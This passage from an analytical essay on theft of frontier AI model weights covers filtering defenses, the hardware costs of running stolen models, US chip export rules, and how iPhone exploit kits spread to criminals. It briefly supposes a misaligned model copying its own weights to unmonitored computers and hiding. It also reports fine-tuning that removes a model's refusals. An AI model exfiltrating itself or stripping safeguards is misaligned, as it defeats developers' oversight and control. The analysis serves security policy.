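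The protection is still modest in absolute terms. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, someone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think a shortage of good data may be a bigger obstacle. The collection of biology papers they used in the attack was part of a project that cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. A shortage of data might stop a small group, but probably not a government that had already stolen a frontier model.

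The filtered models could also still use information given to them, and they did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. An additional defense that disrupts how a model processes such material prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model adds less in such cases, since anyone who can find the right passage can also read it.

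In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi filtered the training data and also regularly pushed the model away from the unwanted subject while it learned everything else. They used ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for that subject. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers it took for each model to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, with suppression after training | Filtering, with suppression during training |
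|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression during training made the knowledge about 20 times harder to restore than filtering alone, up from three times in the smallest. If that trend continued, frontier models might become quite resistant, but the largest model is tiny compared with a frontier model, so the trend may not hold at that scale. Even 2.09 million tokens is also only about a ten-thousandth of the text the model originally learned from.

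Other evidence on filtering is also mixed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Rathi and Radford, who found that filtering reduced unwanted knowledge more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters. It also describes Evo 2, a biological model whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. Researchers later improved some of its dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work too burdensome for most attackers.

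These methods could make a stolen model less useful for biological weapons, because the knowledge needed is specialized and comes from a fairly small set of documents. They are less promising for other uses. Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open problem because attackers and defenders need such similar skills. A model that can't find a flaw in Postern can't help its programmers fix it. Fraud relies on ordinary writing. A developer that uses its own model for AI research won't want to remove the model's research ability.

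### Why a lab's strongest model may be the least protected

Even in biology, developers have a commercial reason to leave the knowledge in the model. Anthropic offers advanced biology abilities to vetted researchers through Mythos 5.2 and restricts the same abilities in Fable 5.2. Controls outside the weights let the company serve both the researchers and Fable's users with one model. If it filtered the knowledge out, it would need to train a second model for the researchers, and thieves would have just as much reason to steal that model's weights.

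Models also exist for some time before the public can use them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) reports that an early version of Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before releasing it. During this period, a company may still be working on the safeguards it plans to release with the model.

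Some internal versions have no safeguards. Developers make "helpful-only" variants, which don't refuse requests, to measure a model's full abilities. Anthropic used a helpful-only variant of Mythos Preview in a trial of how much the model helped people with virology procedures. A thief who copied such a variant would have no refusals to remove. Delaney and colleagues also expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because competitors would benefit. The most valuable models might then stay internal for longer. But they are probably no easier to steal than released models, and may be harder.

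### What a thief would still lack

Published test scores may exaggerate what a thief would gain, because developers run the tests with their own tools and experts. In the study Anthropic reported, for example, Mythos 5 used protein-design software. Much of gpt-oss's trouble with hacking came from poor use of tools, bad time management and giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues cite research suggesting that a better harness, which tracks progress and hands parts of the job to other copies of the model, could help. A thief with a crude harness might get much weaker results than the developer.

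This objection is becoming less important for hacking. Earlier Claude models struggled to play the video game Pokémon FireRed even with a harness that gave them extra tools, but Anthropic says Fable 5 finished it using little more than images of the screen. A model can also help write a harness, which is a much smaller job than some it has already done. In an early test, Fable 5 made a change throughout a 50-million-line codebase in a day. The payments company Stripe said the work would have taken a team more than two months. People outside the AI developers also know how to build harnesses, and customers do it all the time for hosted models. The hacker whom Uren describes often got by with vague instructions.

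The objection is stronger for AI research. The thief would lack the training data, the developer's code for running experiments, and its records of what has already failed. A rival laboratory will have its own versions of these, but a criminal group won't. In biology, a model can explain a procedure without giving the thief the practice needed to carry it out.

Missing tools and knowledge also delay the thief, which shortens the head start. If the lag is seven months and the theft happens on release day, taking four months to set up instead of one would cut the head start from six months to three.

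## What does it take to run a stolen model?

An attacker can run the Postern exploit on an old laptop, because most of the computation happens on the hospital's computer. EternalBlue needed so little computing power that WannaCry could use each infected office computer to attack the next one. Almost all the work of an exploit goes into finding the flaw and writing the code, before anyone uses it.

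Someone who steals a model avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay for the computing power to run it, and each new token requires another pass through the model. Running a frontier model takes a cluster, a group of data center chips with connections fast enough for them to share one calculation.

### Memory and speed

A chip can work at full speed only on numbers in its fast memory. A thief therefore needs enough of this memory to hold all of the model's weights, or parameters. The space each parameter takes up depends on how precisely the software stores it. Two bytes is common, but software can round each number to fit into one byte or less, with some loss of quality.

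Each conversation needs memory too. The software keeps intermediate results for every token the model has read so far, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. These results take up more space as the conversation gets longer. The total memory needed is

M = Nb + ck,

where N is the number of parameters, b the bytes per parameter, c the number of conversations at once and k the working memory for each conversation.

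Speed depends mostly on how quickly the hardware can read the model's weights. For each token, the chips have to read all the weights that the calculation uses. Many recent models reduce this work by dividing most of their weights into groups, called experts, and using only a few groups per token. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, has 320 billion parameters but uses only 18 billion of them for each token. MindStudio's *Run GLM 5.3 Flash Locally* explains that whoever runs the model still needs enough memory for all of it, because the next token may need different groups.

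A thief could try to save money by leaving the weights on an ordinary disk, but a large model would then run very slowly. If a model has 8 trillion parameters of one byte each and uses 5 percent of them per token, the computer has to read 400 gigabytes for every token. A fast drive that reads 10 gigabytes per second would take 40 seconds per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 11 hours.

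### A model for a desktop and a model for a cluster

At two bytes per parameter, GLM-5.3-Flash takes up about 640 gigabytes, far more than a desktop computer can hold. Unsloth's *GLM-5.3-Flash*, a guide to running the model at home, offers compressed versions. The table shows how often each version's top choice for the next token matches the full model's.

| Version | File size | Memory needed | Same first choice as the full model |
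|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (full) | 642 GB | 650 GB | – |
| 4-bit | 200 GB | up to 210 GB | 92% |
| 3-bit | 120 GB | 128 GB | 82% |
| 1-bit | 93 GB | 100 GB | 71% |

These percentages don't directly measure lost ability, because a different token isn't necessarily a worse one. But an agent that works for hours chooses many thousands of tokens, and heavy compression gives it more chances to go wrong.

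The 3-bit version fits on a desktop machine with 128 gigabytes of memory, such as Nvidia's DGX Spark. Classmethod's *I tested the practical boundary by running 320B GLM-5.3-Flash* describes a test on one such machine. jyn put the cost of suitable hardware at $5,000 to $15,000. In a test jyn cited, a graphics card costing about $6,000 produced around 20 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read.

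Yotta Labs (2026), a computing vendor, gives a much higher minimum of eight data center chips. It assumes that customers will run the official 8-bit version, which takes up about 330 gigabytes, and will use it with long texts. Long texts slow a model down. On one Nvidia B200, a data center chip, Unsloth's 1-bit version produced 63 tokens per second at the start of a conversation but only 21 after about 65,000 tokens. Better software raised the slower speed to 49.

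A model like Mythos Preview is probably much larger. In April 2026, Nathan Lambert roughly estimated what it would take to run one in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. Outside estimates put Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 3 to 5 trillion parameters. Anthropic charged five times as much for Mythos Preview as for Opus, and Lambert guessed that it was about twice as big and less efficient to run. He estimated that running an 8-trillion-parameter model would take on the order of 100 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day, and warned that it might still be very slow. He asked readers not to treat any of these numbers as established.

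The memory formula gives a similar result. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 8 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 100 of them would hold the weights but leave no room for conversations. If the thief compressed the model as heavily as Unsloth's 3-bit version, it would take up 3 terabytes and fit on 38 chips, probably with a similar loss of quality. That is still 25 times as much memory as the compressed GLM-5.3-Flash needs.

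### One copy, many agents and fine-tuning

Running one copy of a model is the lowest of three thresholds for a thief. The next is running many agents at once, which costs surprisingly little more because they can all use the same copy of the weights. Only the working memory has to grow. Suppose each agent needs 5 gigabytes of it (an invented figure) and that each H100 costs $100 a day, as Lambert's estimate implies. An 8-trillion-parameter model would then cost the following:

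| Agents at once | Memory | H100s | Cost per day | Cost per agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.005 TB | 101 | $10,100 | $10,100 |
| 10 | 8.05 TB | 101 | $10,100 | $1,010 |
| 100 | 8.5 TB | 107 | $10,700 | $107 |
| 1,000 | 13 TB | 163 | $16,300 | $16 |

Running one agent takes 101 chips, and running 1,000 takes only 163. In practice, the agents would slow down as more of them shared the chips, and agents on long tasks might need much more working memory. If each agent needed 50 gigabytes of it, 1,000 agents would need 725 chips and cost about $73 per agent per day, which is still less than 1 percent of the cost of running one agent alone.

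Fine-tuning can require the most hardware, depending on what the thief wants to change. Removing refusals takes little hardware. According to jyn, a group called DeAlignAI published a version of GLM-5.3-Flash with refusals removed and reported that it scored 0 percent on a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. Teaching a model a new skill usually takes more computing power, though a thief can leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, which takes somewhat more memory than running the model.

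Retraining all of the weights is far more demanding. A common method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the software must track how it is adjusting each one. GLM-5.3-Flash would need about 5 terabytes, or 64 H100s, even though a desktop can run the compressed model. An 8-trillion-parameter model would need 128 terabytes, or 1,600 H100s, at $160,000 a day. A thief who only wants to use the model does not need to retrain it. Retraining matters more to a rival developer that wants to build a better model from the stolen weights.

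### Why commercial prices understate a thief's costs

Paying customers can use AI for hacking cheaply. AISI used the developers' advertised prices to estimate the cost of one attempt at its long simulated attack, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The estimate was roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents on short tasks that both models always solved.

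A thief would pay much more per attempt than a commercial provider, mainly because the provider has so many customers. Each time it reads the weights, a provider can produce tokens for many conversations at once, and when one customer stops, another takes their place. A thief with one agent pays for the whole cluster even while the agent waits for a website to respond. Large providers can also buy chips and electricity in bulk, and they have engineers who work almost entirely on making models run more efficiently.

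Suppose one of AISI's attempts keeps an agent busy for a day and Opus 4.6 has 4 trillion parameters, the middle of Lambert's range. By the same arithmetic, a thief running one attempt at a time would need 51 H100s and pay $5,100 for an attempt that costs a customer $85. To match the customer's price, the thief would have to keep about 60 agents busy around the clock.

Advertised prices can overstate the thief's costs because they can include a profit and part of the cost of training, which the thief doesn't pay. AISI notes that it ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its real computing costs may have differed. But these differences are probably small next to the cost of an idle cluster.

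Running a stolen model would still cost little by a government's standards. A month on Lambert's cluster would cost about $300,000. Xiao and colleagues paid about $2,000, at commercial rates, for each of Mythos Preview's full Windows exploits. Even at ten times that cost per exploit, a thief spending $300,000 a month would get 15 exploits a month.

### Ways around the barrier

The simplest way to get a cluster is to rent one. A renter needs no building or power supply and can stop paying when the work is done. The risk is that the stolen weights sit on someone else's machines. A cloud company can't easily tell which model a customer is running, but it knows who pays the bill and can give its records to the police. If the developer has discovered the theft, investigators could ask cloud companies about new customers who had recently uploaded several terabytes and rented about 100 chips.

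Thieves might also use stolen cloud accounts. Google's researchers found fraudulent charges of over $100,000 in a day, enough to rent ten clusters like Lambert's for that day. But those charges were for hosted models, and access to hosted models doesn't let a thief run stolen weights. The thief would need an account that can rent chips, and 100 chips would have to be available in the same place. A victim who notices the bill can also shut down the rented machines at once and may find a copy of the weights on them.

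Pooling home computers is much less promising. Holding 8 terabytes would take 63 desktops with 128 gigabytes of memory each. The machines would have to pass intermediate results to one another for every token, over home internet connections thousands of times slower than those inside a cluster.

A thief could rent or use a cluster briefly to distill the stolen model into a smaller one. In a month, 1,000 agents producing 20 tokens per second each would write about 52 billion tokens, at a cost of around $490,000 based on the figures in the table. The thief could then use this text to fine-tune an open-weight model that runs on a desktop. The smaller model would probably fall short of the original, especially on long tasks, but anyone with a copy could run it for the price of a good desktop.

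Small models are improving quickly even without theft. In figures that Unsloth reproduces, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 63.4 on a programming test, compared with 46.2 for GLM-5.2, released two months earlier. AISI had found GLM-5.2 about as good at short hacking tasks as the best closed models of February. If GLM-5.3-Flash is at least as good at hacking as it is at programming, a $10,000 computer could do in August roughly what only frontier models could do six months earlier, minus whatever ability is lost to compression.

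Hardware also improves. A B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so 28 of them could hold the model that fills 100 H100s. B300s are expensive, though. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of them.

The most important way around the barrier is for one person to host the model for everyone else. Lambert argued that far fewer people could run a model like Mythos Preview than could download it, so its release would not put a devastating weapon in the hands of "every teenager connected to the internet". That is true of hosts, but 1,000 people could use the cluster in the table at once with only a cheap phone, and each would need to pay only about $16 a day to cover the host's costs. The price of hardware therefore limits the number of hosts much more than the number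 of users.

People who use a stolen model through a host are easier to stop. Someone who downloads EternalBlue can keep using it whatever happens to the people who published it, but the host's users lose access when the host shuts down. The host can also read every request and might report or blackmail its customers. A government that had stolen a model would have little reason to take customers, since each additional user makes the developer more likely to learn of the theft.

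### The American rule on remote access to chips

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could get around this by renting the same chips in other countries. Since 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, had held that renting out computing power was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a rule of November 19, 2026 considerably narrows that exception.

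The rule requires suppliers to obtain a license before sending advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. According to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), exporters now also need a license to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that files monthly reports.

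BIS measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule applies above 12 million TPP at one data center or a group of linked ones. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the rule's aim as preventing access to enough computing power for "training or running" advanced models. The threshold seems better suited to training. Lambert's cluster of 100 H100s reaches only 13 percent of it, and the cluster for 1,000 agents reaches 21 percent. Even if each agent needed 50 gigabytes of working memory, the 725 chips required would fall just short. Only the 1,600 chips for retraining all the weights would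 clearly exceed it. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips abroad to run a stolen model without the data center needing a license under this part of the rule. It would have more trouble renting enough to develop the model further or to run many thousands of agents.

The rule also targets companies from particular countries. A criminal group with a front company in Europe falls outside it unless someone discovers who owns the company. BIS expects data centers and exporters to investigate their customers' ownership, which could expose some front companies and leave records for investigators. But the rule's requirements don't depend on which model a customer runs or where the customer got it. The rule also removed an export classification for model weights from a 2025 regulation that the government never enforced. The classification would have affected developers sending weights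 abroad legally, but a thief would have ignored it.

Chips already in China are another large gap. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (*No Red Flags*, 2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up there. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that would be around a million chips, or ten thousand times as many as in Lambert's cluster. Part of the evidence is that China's recorded imports of Taiwanese servers are 75 times Taiwan's reported exports of servers to China. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that this category includes ordinary servers that need no license, so the total is uncertain. However, the estimate would have to be thousands of times too high for the Chinese government to lack enough chips to run one stolen model.

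Nanos and colleagues also point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad. That would be a risky place to run a model stolen from an American company, because US police could seize the machines.

In the short run, the rule may have made chips easier for others to get. Stan (2026) reported in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that sellers were offering thousands of B300s meant for data centers with Chinese customers. Rental prices in Asia dipped as the owners looked for customers elsewhere. One vendor in Shenzhen said Russians and Iranians were also buying Nvidia chips there. A thief needs only a few dozen B300s, so it is hard to shut thieves out completely when thousands are for sale.

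More hardware controls would also take time to work. jyn argues that a ban on new graphics chips and computers with large memories would give defenders only a little more time, because it would not affect the machines people already own. This objection is strong for models like GLM-5.3-Flash, which run on ordinary desktops, but weaker for the largest models, since far fewer people own 100 data center chips.

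### Who can get past the barrier

Someone with an ordinary computer can't run a stolen frontier model alone, because it requires a cluster. They can still use the model if someone else hosts it, or run a smaller model that someone else has distilled from it.

A small criminal group could afford Lambert's cluster for a few days or weeks, but it would also need people who can run a huge model across 100 chips and a supplier who asks few questions. These requirements would probably delay such a group more than stop it. The delay can still remove most of the benefit of having the stolen model, because it shortens the group's head start over people using free models. A group that needs six months to get the model running might do better to wait for a comparable free one, which will come with instructions and working software.

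Waiting for a frontier model to become cheap enough to run at home makes even less sense. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year. By then, a smaller, free model would probably do the same work as the stolen one on the same computer.

Large AI developers, cloud companies and governments with their own AI programs already have the chips and the engineers. For them, 100 H100s are a minor expense, and hardware costs affect only how many agents they can run and how much they can retrain the model. They are also the most likely to get the stolen model running soon enough to use most of the head start.

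## Who ends up with a leaked exploit, and who would end up with stolen weights?

Governments and large companies are the best equipped to run a stolen frontier model, but a stolen file can spread beyond its first holder. Exploits built for intelligence work have repeatedly ended up with criminals. Whether stolen weights would spread the same way depends on what each holder gains by passing them on.

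### How Coruna changed hands

Coruna is a kit for breaking into iPhones that visit a web page. It contains 23 exploits in five chains, each of which takes over a phone in steps. For example, one exploit runs the attacker's code in the browser, and another takes control of the core of iOS, the phone's operating system. The kit checks the phone's model and iOS version, then picks the exploits that fit. Together the chains cover iOS versions released between September 2019 and December 2023.

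Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces the kit through three groups of users in 2025. In February, Google captured part of an exploit chain that a surveillance company's customer was using against chosen targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid the kit on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of shops and industrial suppliers, and attacked only selected visitors from one area. By the end of the year, a criminal group in China had put it on a very large number of fake finance websites, where it attacked vulnerable iPhones anywhere in the world. The criminals' version searched notes for phrases such as "bank account" and stole from more than a dozen cryptocurrency apps.

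This last campaign was by far the broadest. iVerify, a phone security company that studied Coruna separately, estimated that at least 42,000 devices were affected, according to CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack* (2026).

Coruna worked for all three groups, although Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) notes that Apple had patched all the flaws by the time Google saw the kit in use. One exploit from February 2025 relied on a flaw that Apple had fixed in January 2024. A surveillance company's customer was therefore still successfully using a year-old N-day, and the Chinese criminals used the same exploit almost a year after that.

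The criminals also helped others learn from the kit by installing a test version on at least one site. That version left the exploits readable and showed their internal names. Google warned that several groups now had advanced techniques they could reuse with new flaws. Attackers keep what they learned from reading an exploit even after a patch stops it.

### Who built Coruna

Google established who used the Coruna exploit kit and in what order, but did not say who made it. It described how the kit spread as "unclear", though it suspected an active market in second-hand exploits.

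iVerify went further. On March 3, 2026, iVerify (2026) announced that it had "some evidence" of a leaked US government framework. iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026), dated the same day, was more confident. It described the kit as very likely American, then leaked or stolen and resold. iVerify's cofounder Rocky Cole told CyberScoop that the code was superb and that its comments resembled the inside jokes of programmers in the US defense industry. These clues are suggestive, but good code and fluent English aren't unique to the United States.

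The technical evidence is stronger, though it points to an earlier campaign, not directly to a country. According to Kaspersky's *Coruna*, one of the kit's exploits is an updated version of one from Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that Kaspersky discovered on its own employees' iPhones. Coruna has four more exploits for the core of iOS, built on the same code, and its makers wrote two of them after Kaspersky exposed the campaign. Kaspersky concluded that Coruna was a later version of the same framework, not a kit assembled from other people's work. The Russian government has blamed the United States for Operation Triangulation. The NSA declined to comment, according to CyberScoop.

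Much less evidence supports the reported link to an American contractor. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a TechCrunch article in which two anonymous former L3Harris employees said the company's Trenchant division had developed at least part of Coruna. Schneier adds that a Trenchant employee seems to have sold it to the Russian government. A Trenchant executive did sell exploits to a Russian broker, but nobody has publicly shown that Coruna was among them.

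### The executive who sold exploits

Peter Williams stole eight exploit components from Trenchant over three years, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Trenchant sold such tools only to the US government and select allies, but Williams sold the stolen components to a broker whose customers include the Russian government. He sold them for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and admitted this had cost Trenchant $35 million.

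Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* describes how Williams stole the code. Trenchant kept it on a network that wasn't connected to the internet, but Williams had legitimate access to that network. He copied the code to a portable drive, removed anything that identified him or the company, and sent it to the broker, Operation Zero. In October 2024, Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had some of its code, and it had Williams oversee the person who conducted the internal inquiry. He signed another sale in June 2025, while the FBI was investigating.

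The terms of the sales reflect how easily an exploit can lose its value. Williams agreed to sell the first exploit for about $240,000 and a later one for $2 million. The contracts generally promised some money once the buyer confirmed that the code worked, and more if it kept working. In one case he also agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. If a patch had made the exploit useless, the buyer could have withheld the remaining payments.

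Williams lost control of the exploits once he had sold them. He kept selling even after he learned that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians. According to MeriTalk, the US Treasury said that Operation Zero had sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user". The Treasury's sanctions over the sales also covered a suspected member of the Trickbot ransomware gang, whom it accused of helping Operation Zero's owner. A broker with government customers can therefore also have close ties to organized crime.

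Court records don't identify the tools Williams sold. The dates are compatible with the TechCrunch account, since Coruna covers software from as late as December 2023 and Williams was selling from April 2022 to June 2025. But Google first found the kit with a surveillance company's customer, and it isn't known whether or how the kit got from Operation Zero to that customer.

### Learning from an attack

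An exploit can also spread without a theft or a sale, because an attacker has to send it to the victim. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes what seems to be such a case. Buckeye is an espionage group that researchers have linked to China. On March 31, 2016, it attacked a target in Hong Kong with a tool from the Equation Group, the name security companies use for hackers linked to the NSA. The Shadow Brokers published another version of the tool more than a year later.

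Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely rebuilt the tools from network traffic captured during an attack by the NSA-linked Equation Group. Buckeye never used the Equation Group's framework for managing the tools, which suggests that it had obtained only a few pieces. Symantec also considered whether the tools came from a poorly secured server or an insider's leak, but found less support for either. According to Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, Symantec had never before seen a group recover unknown exploits used against it and then use them to attack others.

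Buckeye needed skill of its own to do this, because the captured pieces were not enough to take over a machine. The group added a zero-day that revealed the target's memory layout. *UPSynergy* (Lechtik and Grossman, 2019) also reports signs that the group developed tools in-house. Buckeye used the resulting exploit to spy on a small number of organizations. The tools became a widespread danger only when the Shadow Brokers published them.

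Someone who uses a stolen model doesn't send the weights to anyone. A victim might capture an exploit that the model wrote and reuse it, as Buckeye apparently did with another group's exploit, but could not recover the model from the exploit.

### From spies to advertising fraud

DarkSword, another iPhone kit, reached criminals faster than Coruna because somebody published it. Google had seen it used since November 2025 by a surveillance company's customers and the same Russian group that had used Coruna (Roshan and Stein, 2026, *MoldyRoost*). Researchers disclosed it in March 2026. Within a week, a newer version appeared on GitHub, a website where programmers share code (Pogorelec, 2026, *An Instagram ad was all it took*). By August, seven or eight independent groups were using the code (Antipov, 2026, *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub, уже используют семь-восемь независимых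 групп*).

In November, Antipov (2026), in *Шпионское ПО для iPhone больше не для шпионов*, attributed three-quarters of iPhone spyware infections to ordinary criminals. That figure covers only detected infections, and it may overstate the criminals' share because indiscriminate campaigns are easier to detect than those aimed at a few officials. Even so, it is a large share for software that was used mostly by intelligence services a few years earlier.

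Criminals could use the Coruna and DarkSword exploits without becoming experts in iPhone flaws. The operators of MoldyRoost, which Roshan and Stein studied, didn't write the exploits, but they knew how to buy advertisements at scale, hide malicious pages from inspectors and match each visitor's iOS version to an exploit kit. Between May and November 2026, they used at least 480 advertising domains and targeted more than 47 countries. Their software credited each stolen cryptocurrency wallet to the sales channel that had brought in the victim. Pogorelec reports that another operation took over expired web addresses whose scripts many websites still loaded, then sold those sites' visitors to groups that used Coruna and DarkSword.

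States can also use exploits that have become public. The Hacker News' *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (2026) describes an autumn 2026 campaign in which a Russia-linked group used DarkSword on visitors to military and political websites. A government that uses a public kit avoids revealing a secret one, and it may be harder to identify when many criminals are using the same code.

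### Why owners let exploits go

A secret exploit is most valuable to its owner when nobody else is using it, because each additional user makes it more likely that somebody will notice it. After a patch, the owner has less to protect, and Axelrod and Iliev's formula shows how much this can lower the price the owner would accept.

Suppose that letting in a second user would cut the persistence and stealth of their die-roll exploit, whose stakes depend on the roll, by a quarter. If persistence is 0.9 and stealth is 0.45, the owner's best policy is worth 6.52 without the second user and 5.16 with one, so the owner should ask for at least 1.36. Once a patch has cut persistence to 0.4 and stealth to 0.2, those values fall to 4.27 and 4.05, and the owner should accept any price above 0.22.

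The buyer may still get a lot for that price, since a thief who will attack any iPhone doesn't need to reach the well-defended targets that matter to a spy agency. This difference makes a second-hand market possible, and Coruna seems to have passed through one.

Private use doesn't degrade weights, so a thief who sold a copy would mainly lose exclusivity and secrecy. Those are worth the most while no downloadable model is as good, which is also when a buyer would pay the most. By the time the thief stops caring about exclusivity, a free model has usually caught up and the buyer no longer needs the stolen one. Suppose a government would pay $100 million for a copy seven months before a free model catches up, and the price falls in proportion to the time left. It would pay less than $30 million with two months left and nothing once the free model has caught up.

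A second-hand market in weights could still develop if free models fell much further behind. Criminals might then want a two-year-old model that no longer interested the government that stole it, just as they wanted Coruna.

### The two model leaks that became public

In 2023, about a week after Meta began taking researchers' requests for LLaMA, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Al-Sibai concluded in *Facebook’s Powerful ChatGPT Competitor Leaks on 4Chan* that the leaker was probably someone with early access. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people downloading a file also share pieces of it with each other, so there was no single server Meta could ask someone to shut down.

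*Runaway LLaMA* lists four models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. People were using them almost immediately. gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023) quotes a March 4 post by someone who had already run the smallest on a graphics card, using about 22 gigabytes of memory. That same month, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which made it possible to run LLaMA on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 fine-tuning the smallest model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, which made it much better at following instructions. Meta had given copies to many researchers, so some of this work would have happened without the leak.

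Miqu appeared on 4chan in January 2024 with no explanation of its origin. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an old Mistral model, VentureBeat reported. Mistral had built that model by further training Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could already download. In early user tests, Miqu matched or beat the best model Mistral had published, according to The Decoder, and on one test it beat every model except GPT-4.

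Both leakers apparently had legitimate copies and gained no money from publishing them, so a leak of weights might also start with someone who was given access. A developer that gives weights to customers or outside testers has to trust all of their employees as well as its own. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers has fewer people to trust, but the Williams case shows that even a senior manager may leak.

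The leaks are weak evidence about what would happen if a frontier model leaked today. At two bytes per parameter, the largest LLaMA model takes up 130 gigabytes, which fits on two H100 chips. The 8-trillion-parameter model in Lambert's estimate would need about 100 chips. At 100 megabits per second, downloading the whole LLaMA family takes about five hours, while the larger model's 8-terabyte file would take more than a week. Hobbyists were the first to use and improve LLaMA, but very few of them could run a current frontier model.

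The lack of a disaster after these leaks is no more informative. Neither model could find and exploit flaws in well-defended software, so criminals had less to gain from them than they would from a model like Mythos Preview. Meta also released the stronger Llama 2 for anyone to download in July 2023, about four and a half months after the LLaMA leak, so the leak mostly gave people early access to capabilities they would soon have had anyway.

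### Keeping the weights

A state that stole a frontier model would probably keep it to itself. Banerjee points out that discovery of the theft would harm the state's diplomatic relations and lead developers to tighten their security. The thief might therefore get only one chance, though Banerjee suspects that a capable attacker would get several. Secrecy is especially valuable because a stolen model is ahead of free ones for only a few months, and a thief who stays undetected may be able to steal the next model too.

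A misaligned model (one whose aims differ from its developer's) might also take its own weights by copying itself to computers that nobody monitors, a possibility Banerjee includes. Such a model would have at least as much reason to hide as a government would.

Weights that are kept secret can still be stolen. Each stolen copy gives other thieves another place to steal from, and the NSA lost control of EternalBlue. The size of the file makes it harder to steal over a network, but it is less of an obstacle to an insider, who could fill an 8-terabyte external hard drive in about 11 hours at 200 megabytes per second. An agency can reduce the risk by letting its staff send requests to the model without access to the file, as AI companies do with their customers, but it would still have to trust the engineers who run the cluster.

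### Selling the weights

A thief could sell a copy of the weights to another government, but Banerjee assumes that only countries racing to build advanced AI would buy one. That is a much smaller market than Operation Zero's. An exploit broker can sell to any police force or gang that wants to break into phones, while a buyer of frontier weights needs a computing cluster and people who can run it.

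A contract like the one Williams signed would also suit stolen weights poorly. His buyer could withhold money if an exploit stopped working, but stolen weights keep working. A buyer of weights would worry mainly that the seller might sell the same file to a rival. The buyer could not detect a second sale by examining the file, and no court would enforce a promise of exclusivity. Buyers would therefore offer less than an exclusive copy is worth, or would trade only with a government they had other reasons to trust.

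A government that stole weights might give an ally a copy in exchange for intelligence, chips or political support instead of money, and such a deal would be easier to keep secret than an auction. But the government would then depend on its ally's security as well as its own, and the sale to Operation Zero shows how soon a tool can pass from its first buyer to someone else. For a state with a valuable head start, that risk probably outweighs what it would get in return in most cases. An insider who stole the weights for money but can't run them has much more reason to sell.

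### Renting out access

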